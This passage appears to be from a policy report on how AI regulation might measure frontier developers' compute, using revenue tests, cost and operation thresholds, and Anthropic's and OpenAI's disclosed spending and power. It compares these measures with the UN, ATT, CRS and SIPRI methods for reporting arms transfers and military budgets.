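A revenue test makes the company, rather than the model, the target of regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, go further, arguing for statutes that cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses.

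Developers do much of what these laws require across the whole company rather than separately for each model. A developer protects all its models' parameters with the same security staff, and it may use an unreleased model internally for months before anyone outside knows its operation count. Regulating the company also avoids much of the dispute over which computing belongs to which model. If a developer distils a small model from its own large one, the law covers the developer whether or not the large model's computing counts toward the small one.

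The state laws combine the two approaches, because a company must have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations before the revenue test applies. A revenue test alone would cover every large company that trains a small model for its own use. Thomson Reuters, for example, has billions of dollars in revenue but used only 4.6×10²³ FLOP to train its model.

Revenue is a poor measure of a developer's resources in some cases. A new laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, spend most of it on computing, and have nothing to sell. Under SB 53 it would be a frontier developer, but not a large one, however much compute it used for training. The revenue test also lags behind fast growth. A company with revenue of $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. The law adds the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under the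 same control, so a small laboratory owned by a large corporation counts as large. It does not add the revenue of outside investors who lack control.

A threshold based on annual spending on AI research and development would cover a laboratory with no sales. It would also count experiments and failed runs, which made up most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. But it would bring back the bookkeeping problems that the market-price rule was designed to avoid. OpenAI reported a 2024 research expense of $1 billion in its documents for investors, while Epoch AI estimated about $2 billion, so the accounting method would have determined whether OpenAI exceeded a threshold between those figures.

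None of these developer tests covers a capable model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek's V4-Pro used about 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, about a tenth of the American threshold. California's legislature acknowledged this problem in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks later and may need further legislation.

### Should cost and compute each be enough?

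SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act required a model to pass both the operations test and the cost test. Casper and colleagues argue in their paper on cost and compute accounting that passing either test should trigger the duties. For example, a developer can pay people to write training data, which costs a lot of money but uses little computing, or generate it with other models, which uses a lot of computing and may cost much less.

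In a hypothetical example, two developers each train a model with 8×10²⁵ operations. One pays $60 million for human-written data, and the other uses another 3×10²⁵ operations to generate its data. Compute costs $69 million per 10²⁶ operations, which is Clark's figure before his allowance for failures.

| | Operations | Compute cost | Compute and data cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data written by people | 8×10²⁵ | $56 million | $116 million |
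| Data generated by models | 1.1×10²⁶ | $76 million | $76 million |

With thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, a law that required meeting both thresholds would cover neither developer. A test of operations alone would cover only the second developer, and a test of total cost alone would cover only the first. If meeting either threshold were enough, the law would cover both developers, which seems right if the two kinds of data make the models about equally capable.

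But the argument depends on what "cost" includes. Both state bills counted only the cost of computing, so the $60 million for writers would not have counted. Under their definition the first developer's cost is $56 million, and making cost a separate trigger would not help. At a standard price, compute cost is chip-hours multiplied by the same number for everyone, so a separate cost trigger would mainly make the law stricter whenever chip rents rose. At October's $4.50 an hour, a $100 million trigger would have covered models trained with about 4.3×10²⁵ operations or more, by Clark's full method.

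To do what Casper and colleagues want, a law would have to count more of the cost of development, including data and probably staff. Thomson Reuters' whole project, for example, cost about 90 times as much as the chip time for its final run. But a wider measure has no standard market price, and it would rise with high salaries or an expensive copyright licence that added little to what the model could do. This may be acceptable for a first filter if a developer can then show that its model isn't dangerous, but it would be a weak basis for fines.

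The other disagreement is over which compute to count. Casper and colleagues want to include the teacher behind a distilled model, while the European Commission's guidelines leave out the teacher's training. The SB 53 definition, which New York and Illinois copied, includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but doesn't mention teachers or generated data. In the invented case, the second developer could argue that its total was only 8×10²⁵ operations, because the 3×10²⁵ used to generate data were not part of the training run.

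Such omissions used to matter less. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its act. Developers now also use substantial compute for distillation, data generation, models that score answers, and reasoning training, which the rules often leave out.

The only earlier public guidelines Casper and colleagues knew of for this kind of accounting came from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI companies that, they pointed out, represents the industry's interests. Its members gain from any rule that leaves computing out of the total, though companies also know best which records they can keep. In its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, the forum says it would prefer thresholds based directly on what models can do. Until those are ready, it accepts compute as a useful proxy and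 suggests that it could be one of several triggers for testing a model. This is closer to Casper and colleagues' either-or rule than to SB 1047, under which a model could exceed the operation limit and still not be covered because the computing had become cheap.

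## Anthropic's share-offering filing: compute reported in dollars

In autumn 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its accounts to sell shares to the public. A state that applies a revenue test can now easily check the company's revenue. The accounts are also the fullest statement of computing costs by any frontier developer.

The dollar figures appear in Anthropic's Form S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before offering shares. Anthropic (2026) announced a confidential draft on 1 June. It made the S-1 public on 26 October and added third-quarter results on 2 November, so the published accounts run to 30 September. On 18 November it set the share price at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

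### What Anthropic spent

Josh You (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The first two rows of the table are Anthropic's figures, and the other two are estimates from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

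| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The last row is the total minus the two rows above it. It made up two thirds of the spending in 2026. It is a poor measure of training compute because it also covers experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude. That internal use could be large, since Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

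Other companies have been more specific in their accounts. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai both listed their shares in January 2026, and Epoch AI found separate figures in their documents for research and development compute and for inference. MiniMax spent $142 million on the first and $38 million on the second in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million in the first half of that year. (Some researchers want all large developers to publish a split of this kind.)

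Even an exact split in dollars could differ from the split in operations. Anthropic runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides them, according to Tom's Hardware. Serving customers took at most 27% of the money in the first half of 2026, but if the chips used for serving did twice as many operations per dollar as the others, it could have taken more than 40% of the operations. The dollar split also depends on the accounting method. If Anthropic kept chips ready for busy hours and trained on them at night, it could charge their cost to customers, to research, or to each by the hour.

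The total also combines Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics chips from Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic gives no percentage for any of them and no capacity in chips or gigawatts.

### The same billion at two prices

A reader who knew the chip mix would still need the prices. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month to rent 110,000 Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in SpaceX's AI data centres, or about $11.20 per chip-hour. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that this is roughly twice the spot price, the price for immediate rental without a long contract.

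Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on GB200s over a year, one at $5.60 an hour and the other at $11.20. The table uses values from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which counts a GB200 as 2.53 H100-equivalents and allows 2,090 watts for the chip and its share of the other computing equipment.

| | At $5.60 an hour | At $11.20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $1 billion | $1 billion |
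| Chip-hours | 179 million | 89 million |
| Chips running all year | 20,400 | 10,200 |
| H100-equivalents | 51,600 | 25,800 |
| Power | 43 MW | 21 MW |

The second developer reports the same spending but has half the capacity. It may be paying more for features that spot rentals lack, though. Patel argues that leading developers cannot rely on spot rentals because they need large clusters and tight security for their models and customers' data.

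Anthropic's third quarter shows the problem on a larger scale. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, but customers wanted more than it had booked. So it bought $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that Anthropic blamed its $567 million operating loss mainly on this purchase.

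According to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*, compute cost Anthropic 48% of sales in the second quarter, which works out to about $5.6 billion. In the third quarter it cost $9.9 billion, a rise of 77%. How much capacity grew depends on the price of short-term capacity. Assuming that Anthropic had none in the second quarter and that its other prices stayed the same, total capacity grew by about a third if short-term capacity cost twice as much per unit, because the $5 billion spent on it in the third quarter bought only what $2.5 billion would have bought on the usual terms. If short-term capacity cost 50% more, total capacity grew by nearly half.

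The same purchase affects Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute, a ratio it reports to investors. The ratio rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.72 in the third. More expensive chips probably explain part of the fall, but the ratio also changes with Claude's prices and how much research Anthropic does.

### Audit, liability and commitments

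The main advantage of the dollar figures is that outside auditors have checked some of them. An S-1 has to include audited annual accounts, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that the filing would give the public its first audited figures from Anthropic. US rules do not require an audit of part-year figures, so the 2025 total, which Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* put at $7.33 billion, was probably checked more strictly than the half-year and quarterly numbers.

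The filing is also a check on earlier estimates. Epoch AI had relied on a press report that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and allowed for an error of about 20% either way. The figure in the filing is 8% higher, though it may cover slightly more than cloud computing.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy the shares can sue over a false or misleading statement of an important fact in the S-1. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake, and its directors, banks and auditors can be liable too unless they show that they took reasonable care. The EU's guidelines, by comparison, accept an operation count that is off by 30%. An error of that size in Anthropic's 2025 compute bill would be $2.2 billion and could easily lead to lawsuits and corrected accounts.

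But auditors check whether the company owed the money and recorded it properly. They have no reason to check what the chips computed. Anthropic could move thousands of chips from small experiments to a final training run without changing its accounts.

Reporting in dollars also lets Anthropic add its spending on Trainium chips to its spending on Nvidia chips without choosing a conversion ratio, because the prices already act as weights. But those prices may reflect more than the chips. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both also sell Claude to their own customers for a fee, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Either company could accept a low price in one contract with Anthropic and make up for it in another.

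The accounts also cover future spending. By early November Anthropic had signed purchase and lease commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September and about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. The rest extends to 2045. Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year in the third quarter, so outsiders can see that it plans to expand a great deal.

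The table lists the largest contracts, using details from Tom's Hardware and the amended Google figure from Hindustan Times.

| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs, leased as equipment | $161 billion | Only on default |
| Google | TPUs | $121 billion | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | With 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
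| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | In limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | Nvidia | $41.3 billion | Partly, if Lambda cannot secure a building in time |

These contracts add up to about $643 billion, so at least a quarter of the $895.4 billion seems to belong to other deals. Some of the amounts are minimums and others are maximums. Broadcom's rent covers equipment that Anthropic will install in rented data centres, while a cloud contract normally includes the building and electricity. A dollar paid to Broadcom should therefore buy more TPU capacity than a dollar paid to Google, but Anthropic will also have to pay for data centre space and electricity to use the chips.

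Published totals have varied for similar reasons. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* gives one total of $518 billion, from a confidential draft, and another of up to $807 billion, which MarketWatch estimated from the individual deals. Tom's Hardware reached the same upper figure by including $125–150 billion of later TPU capacity. The $895.4 billion total excludes that capacity because Anthropic has not fixed the amount.

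### OpenAI's gigawatts

OpenAI has instead disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. No other frontier developer has directly disclosed its power capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, notes that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public only through press reports.

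The power figures come without an auditor's report, and OpenAI has an interest in making its computing capacity look large. In April 2026, it told investors that this capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

Power capacity doesn't account for the efficiency of the chips. By Epoch AI's values, 1.9 gigawatts could run about 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 2.3 million H100s. To choose a figure between these, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had been selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier, which allows time for installation. It divides the power among the chip types, calculates how many of each type its share could run, and converts them to H100-equivalents by peak speed.

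The estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The range allows for a small chance that OpenAI's figure covers cooling and other building overheads, which would leave less power for the chips. The estimate grew 17-fold from the end of 2023 while power grew only about ninefold, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from its spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which converts to 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, with a range of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The two methods were further apart for the end of 2024, when the estimate was 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power method because the spending method requires guessing both rental prices and how spending rose within each year.

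For Anthropic at the end of 2024, spending was all it had. Epoch AI estimated that the company was then spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and paying $1.95 per H100-equivalent for each hour:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents

The 90% range is 145,000 to 298,000. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI used a power figure of 1.4 gigawatts from an OpenAI memo to investors about Anthropic. It allowed for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts and assumed that Trainium2 chips used about half of the power. Raising that share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

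Anthropic's April deal with Amazon does not give a reliable rate for converting Anthropic's dollars to power. Axios reported the deal as more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts, which combines a minimum payment with a maximum capacity that will arrive over several years. If all 5 gigawatts ran for the whole decade, a gigawatt would cost about $2 billion a year, while OpenAI's figures for 2025 imply around $13 billion. Differences between chips could hardly explain so large a gap.

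### Comparing the developers

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. They cover capacity for research, training and inference together.

| Developer | Median | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | A guess at its share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's estimate of its power |
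| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | A guess at its share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | The size of its data centres |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range, probably because most of its chips were in two large data centres that Epoch AI had studied closely. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are the widest because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips between frontier AI and other work, such as choosing advertisements. A report of Google's total computing, in any unit, would not show how it is divided.

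For Anthropic and OpenAI, the size of the gap depends on the unit.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cloud spending in 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 42% |
| Power at the end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 74% |
| H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 68% |

Using the $7.33 billion from Anthropic's accounts raises the first share only to 45%. Epoch AI suggests Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, which would raise the year-end figures more than the annual bill. Trainium chips and TPUs may also have cost less than OpenAI's Nvidia chips, or OpenAI's memo may have measured power differently from the reported bills.

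The companies' contracts also affect what their spending covers. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic pays for the computing and records all the revenue. When a customer used an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the computing and recorded only 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI thinks its estimates for the two companies could change by 10–25% depending on how such sales are treated.

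Anthropic's newer accounts allow only a rough update. At its third-quarter spending rate of about $39.5 billion a year, Anthropic could have rented 3 million H100-equivalents at $1.50 an hour, or 1.5 million at $3. Epoch AI's $1.95 was a 2024 price, and rents have risen since. Half of Anthropic's third-quarter spending also went on capacity that cost more than its usual contracts.

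## Arms transfers: counts, prices and SIPRI's capability index

Governments have compared one another's arms purchases for decades, and they face the same choice of unit as anyone comparing Anthropic's computing with OpenAI's. The United Nations asks its members how many weapons they bought and sold. The US Congressional Research Service and many national governments report the value of arms transfers in money. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives each type of weapon a score and adds up the scores.

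### How the UN came to count weapons

In 1988 the UN General Assembly asked for a study of how to make arms sales less secret. A group of government experts finished the *Study on ways and means of promoting transparency in international transfers* in July 1991. They argued that some countries built up excessive forces because they knew too little about what others were buying. The experts mainly wanted to prevent such misjudgements and encourage restraint.

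They listed eight kinds of information that a state could give about a transfer:

- the supplier and recipient
- the final user
- the date of the agreement or delivery
- the type of arms
- their basic performance characteristics
- the quantity
- the financial terms
- any technical support and training

Reporting all eight would reveal the most, but the experts expected security and commercial objections. They suggested starting with the supplier, recipient, delivery date, type and quantity.

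This left out performance and price, the two best indicators of quality. The experts thought asking for performance data might go too far, because disclosure should not make a country more vulnerable to attack, especially a surprise attack. Economic information could help outsiders judge the burden of arms purchases, and states could add it later. The experts also expected a register of basic facts to raise fewer technical problems than the UN's existing reports on military budgets.

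The General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991. Keith (1997) explains in *The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* that the Register asks governments for yearly figures in seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles and missile launchers. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited weapons in the same five categories that begin this list, to make surprise attacks and large offensives harder.

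### Unlike weapons in one category

A count treats every weapon in a category as equal. In 1995 Poland exported 72 tanks and France exported 25. The Polish tanks were T-72s, a Soviet design from the 1970s, while the French ones were Leclercs, then among the newest tanks in the world. Belgium exported one combat aircraft that year, an old Mirage fighter for a Polish museum.

Readers know this only because the three countries added descriptions. Keith found that 86% of exporters added them for 1995, but the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom, which were among the largest, did not.

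The missile category also combines very different weapons. Its total for 1992 was about 67,000, of which 50,328 were artillery rockets that Brazil sold to Saudi Arabia. The 1993 total was below 5,000.

To rank countries across all seven categories, Keith calculated each country's share of world exports in every category and averaged the seven shares. The United States came first in 1995 with 48%. This method avoids adding ships to missiles, but it still implies a conversion ratio between them. Since each category has the same weight, a warship counts for more when countries trade fewer warships. Nobody chooses the ratio, which depends entirely on that year's trade. One warship counted as much as 51 tanks in 1993 and 27 in 1994.

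### Checking buyers against sellers

Both the buyer and the seller can report a transfer to the Register, so outsiders can compare their returns. Keith did this for the first four years, counting two returns as a match if their numbers were within 10% of each other.

| | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All transfers reported | 193 | 190 | 209 | 187 |
| Both sides reported, numbers match | 56 (29%) | 51 (27%) | 57 (27%) | 44 (24%) |
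| Both sides reported, numbers differ | 16 | 16 | 12 | 18 |
| Other side sent a return but omitted this transfer | 64 | 57 | 82 | 64 |
| Other side sent no return | 57 | 60 | 52 | 54 |
| No state to check against, such as transfers to UN peacekeepers | 0 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The match rate is low mostly because one side's report is missing. When both sides reported a transfer, their numbers matched in 208 of 270 cases, or 77%.

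A single disagreement can still distort a total. For 1995, the United States reported sending 2,208 missiles or launchers to Greece, while Greece reported receiving 16. This difference explains nearly all of the gap between the highest world total for the category (4,148) and the lowest (1,855). Greece may have counted only launchers, but the American report had no description that would confirm or rule this out.

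Keith attributes the discrepancies to technical errors, disagreements over when a transfer took place, weapons listed in the wrong category, and states that did not take part. The United Nations experts had expected some returns to conflict, and suggested that a consultative commission or even verification could follow in the longer term. In 1997 Keith was still proposing that UN staff be able to query a government's return.

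A training run normally has no buyer whose report could confirm the developer's. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company could confirm the chip-hours, though it might not know how many of them were used for training.

### Who reports today

UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), a letter to governents from the UN's disarmament office, says 75 states reported to the Register in 2025, up from 71 the year before. More than 90 states eventually reported for each of the Register's first four years.

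UNODA nevertheless estimates that the Register captures about 90% of the volume of the global arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. Exporters' returns also cover buyers that don't report. Saudi Arabia sent no return in the first four years, but Keith could follow its purchases through its suppliers' returns. When only the seller reports, though, nobody can check its figure against the buyer's.

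South East Asian states reported to the Register at high rates in its first two decades but at low rates in recent years, according to SIPRI's *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia* (Wezeman, George and Wezeman, 2024). The paper identifies practical obstacles: little time between the request and the deadline, staff turnover, and a need for more training.

They also describe the Register as discriminating against importing states. Countries should report the tanks they import every year, but can choose whether to report the ones they build themselves. The officials in South East Asia did not think this harmed the Register's wider purpose. A similar gap would arise if AI companies had to report the chips they bought from others but not the ones they designed themselves.

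### Reporting numbers or values

The Arms Trade Treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in 2013, requires its members to report arms transfers each year, giving either the number of weapons or their financial value. The treaty allows financial values so that states can protect sensitive information without leaving a transfer out entirely.

*Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) examined the public reports for 2024. Of the 35 states that reported exports, 27 gave only numbers and eight gave some combination of numbers and values. No state reported its imports only by value.

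States disagree on whether the quantity or the value of an arms transfer is more sensitive. Sweden gave the quantities of some major weapons it exported but classified their value. Australia gave the value of unmanned combat aircraft it sent to Ukraine but not the quantity. A state that publishes both also reveals the average price, which a seller might not want future customers to know.

A legal duty to report has not produced full reporting either. By October 2025, 72 of the 113 states that owed a report for 2024 had sent one, and 22 of those 72, including China, did not make theirs public. Control Arms' *Twelfth Conference of States Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty* (2026), a statement from a campaign group, gives a reporting rate of 68% as of a later date.

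### What arms exports are worth in money

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) estimates the value of arms exports to help Congress oversee the trade. *Measuring International Arms Transfers*, a SIPRI fact sheet (Holtom, Bromley and Simmel 2012), describes its method. The figures cover weapons, ammunition, spare parts, military construction, training and other services. For foreign exporters, the CRS uses estimated selling prices, which probably come from classified sources. For American exports, it counts sales between governments but leaves out commercial sales because it doubts the quality of the data on them.

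Some national governments publish the value of weapons delivered, while others publish the value of contracts signed or export licences granted. A company may deliver the weapons years after a licence is granted, or not at all.

SIPRI's *Financial value of the global arms trade* combines these figures into a rough world total, at least $138 billion for 2022. SIPRI uses the value of deliveries where a country publishes it, then the full value of contracts, then half the value of licences. It doubles Canada's figure because Canada leaves out exports to the United States, which make up more than half of its arms exports. China publishes no overall figure.

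### How SIPRI scores a weapon

SIPRI's trend-indicator value is an index that allows a tank and a frigate to go into the same total. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* sets out the procedure. SIPRI starts from a core set of weapons whose unit production costs it knows. It scores other weapons by comparing them with this set on size, weight, speed, range, payload, electronics, engine, armament, materials and year of production. The total for a delivery is then:

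index value = number delivered × score of a new weapon × condition weight

The condition weight is 1 for a new weapon, 0.4 for one that has served in another country's forces, and 0.66 for a used one that the supplier has significantly refurbished or modified.

In 2025 the United States delivered six new F-15 fighters to Qatar. Each scores 75 million units on SIPRI's index, so the delivery counts as 450 million. France delivered four used Rafale fighters to Croatia. A new Rafale scores 55 million units but a used one scores 22 million, so the four count as 88 million.

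Like the US computer price index, SIPRI's index uses both money and technical characteristics. But SIPRI bases its weights on production costs and analysts' comparisons, while the computer index used a regression on what buyers paid. A shortage that doubled the price of a fighter would therefore not change the fighter's score. SIPRI also applies any change in method to earlier years, so that a revision does not look like a change in the arms trade.

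The condition weights are crude because a used aircraft counts for 40% of a new one of the same type whether it is five years old or 25. The totals also depend on whether SIPRI classes a weapon as used or refurbished. In 2011 Germany delivered 59 refurbished Leopard 2 tanks to Singapore, which SIPRI valued at 156 million units. If SIPRI had classed them as used, their value would have been 94 million, and Germany's total exports that year would have been about 5% lower.

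SIPRI covers major weapons and some important components, such as engines and radars. It leaves out most small arms, most ammunition, and services such as repairs, because public information is too limited to track everything.

### Germany's exports in 2011

Holtom and colleagues compare the three sources' figures for Germany. The ranks are among the world's arms exporters.

| Source | What it covers | 2011 figure | Rank in 2011 | Rank in 2010 |
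|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI | Major weapons delivered | 1.2 billion index units | 5th | 3rd |
| CRS | Weapons and services delivered | $1.6 billion | 6th | 5th |
| German government | "War weapons" delivered | €1.3 billion ($1.65 billion) | Not available | 4th |

The three figures are close only by coincidence. Holtom and colleagues think such matches make readers more likely to mistake SIPRI's units for dollars. They warn against comparing the index with GDP, military spending or sales, and recommend using it to measure trends and countries' shares of the total.

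Germany ranks behind the United States, Russia, France and China in SIPRI's index, and behind the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and Italy in the CRS estimates.

The CRS figure is probably too low, because it covers far more than the German government's list of war weapons, yet its total is slightly smaller. Holtom and colleagues found a clearer example in the estimates for 2006. The CRS put Germany's new contracts with developing countries at $1.9 billion, based on submarine deals with Brazil and Israel. According to public sources, those two deals alone were worth at least $2.6 billion.

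The figures for future exports are much further apart. The CRS estimated that Germany signed $100 million of contracts in 2011, while the German government granted individual export licences worth €5.4 billion ($6.9 billion), almost 70 times as much. It also granted collective licences, worth almost as much again, for joint projects. A contract and a licence are different events, and the licences cover other equipment as well as war weapons, so knowing that both figures measure planned exports in money is not enough to compare them.

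### The Marder vehicles for Chile

The examples that Holtom and colleagues give from Germany's 2011 deliveries show how seldom prices are public.

| Delivery in 2011 | Index units each | Index total | Published price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 patrol ships to Brunei | 63 million | 189 million | None |
| 59 refurbished Leopard 2 tanks to Singapore | 2.64 million | 156 million | None |
| 55 helicopters built under licence in the United States | 2.2 million | 121 million | $3 billion for 345, including $2 billion for support |
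| About 7 used Marder vehicles to Chile | 0.7 million | 4.9 million | €7.3 million for 146 |
| About 40 vehicle engines to Spain | 0.1 million | 4 million | None |

The Marder is an armoured vehicle that carries infantry into battle. Chile agreed to buy 146 from Germany's surplus for €7.3 million, or €50,000 each. In SIPRI's index, a new Marder scores 1.75 million units and a used one scores 40% of that, or 0.7 million, so the whole order scores about 102 million. If all 146 had arrived in 2011, they would have made up about 8% of Germany's arms exports in SIPRI's index but only 0.6% of the government's figure in euros.

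The contrast with the helicopters is just as large. The United States paid about $1.30 per index unit for them, excluding the support contract, while Chile paid about 9 cents per unit for its vehicles. Germany probably accepted a low price because it no longer needed the vehicles, but they gave Chile's army the same capability as they would have at full price. The €7.3 million figure is useful to anyone studying the German arms industry, but a neighbour of Chile would care more about the 146 vehicles and what they can do.

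Prices can mislead for other reasons. A government may give weapons away, as Portugal did when it donated major weapons to Ukraine, according to Stohl and Bramlett. A seller may also agree to offsets that the contract price does not show, such as investing in the buyer's country. Similarly, the prices in Amazon's and Google's computing contracts with Anthropic are hard to interpret because both companies have invested in Anthropic.

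SIPRI's index credits Germany with all 121 million units for the helicopters, a tenth of the country's total, because the design was German. But much of the money for building them may have stayed in the United States.

The index also may not measure capability, because production cost is only a rough guide to what a weapon can do in war. Holtom and colleagues wrote in 2012 that the index reflects "military capability", but SIPRI now says, more cautiously, that it represents the transfer of "military resources".

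A few large deliveries can also dominate a year's total. Between 2010 and 2011, Germany's arms exports fell by half in SIPRI's index and by 38% in the government's euro figures. SIPRI averages over five years to smooth out such swings. An analyst in Global Issues' *Global Arms Flow Jump Nearly 10 per cent as European Demand Soars* (2026) accepted that this reduces volatility but pointed out that it can also obscure sudden political changes.

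The index also depends on incomplete public sources, which often disagree about dates, numbers and the type of weapon. SIPRI says it makes cautious estimates, marks uncertain figures with brackets and revises its records when new information appears. The index relies partly on governments' own counts, because the UN Register is one of its main sources.

For each deal, SIPRI lists the weapon type and the numbers ordered and delivered, so a reader who disagrees with the 40% weight can apply a different one. Readers cannot do this with the CRS estimates, because the CRS combines its weapon counts over three years and whole regions, with no separate entry for Germany.

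## Military spending: the UN reporting form and the CIA's Soviet estimates

Figures on arms transfers leave out most of what an army costs, including soldiers' pay, fuel and the weapons a country builds for itself. Military spending covers all of these, and governments have tried since the 1920s to use it for arms control.

### The League of Nations debate

The founding treaty of the League of Nations committed members to exchange "full and frank information" about their armaments. According to a history by the United Nations (2010) and SIPRI, the League began a yearbook of forces and defence budgets in 1924, and 60 states sent the League budget figures between 1925 and 1931.

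Governments disagreed about whether a disarmament treaty should limit weapons directly or limit what states spent on them. The League of Nations' 1930 draft convention capped navies by tonnage and land weapons by annual spending. Supporters of the spending limit, including France, argued that outsiders could not count the guns and shells in another country's depots but could trace its spending through its accounts.

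The United States objected to a cap on annual military spending, arguing that its soldiers and weapons cost more than other countries', so an equal sum would buy it a smaller force. Germany, whose weapons the Treaty of Versailles already limited by number and type, wanted direct limits for everyone. A spending cap also would not have reduced existing stocks of weapons, which favoured countries that were already well armed. The disarmament conference of 1932–34 ended without settling the question.

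### From a proposed cut to a reporting form

In 1973 the UN General Assembly, acting on a Soviet proposal, recommended that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their military budgets by 10% and give a tenth of the savings to developing countries. A budget cut covers everything that contributes to military strength, including research, so it can even slow improvements in quality.

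Nobody could tell whether two countries had made equal cuts in military spending. Governments had no common definition of that spending, no agreed way to compare currencies and no means of checking each other's figures. A series of expert groups therefore designed a standard form. In the United Nations' *Reduction of Military Budgets* (1977), one of these groups reviewed the design and governments' comments.

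The form is a grid with rows for what the money buys, such as pay, maintenance, procurement, construction and research, and columns for the forces that use it, such as the army, navy and air force. Each cell is the total of many orders, payments and receipts, and the same transactions should appear in the suppliers' accounts. A state that fills in more cells therefore gives an inspector more places to look for contradictions.

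The form's grid can help readers fill in missing figures. In the United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025), Albania left the air force's cell for procurement and construction blank. The other entries in that column fall 3.24 billion leks short of the column's total, and the other entries in that row fall short of the row's total by the same amount, so a reader can be fairly sure what the missing figure is. If Albania had reported only a national total, nobody could have noticed the gap.

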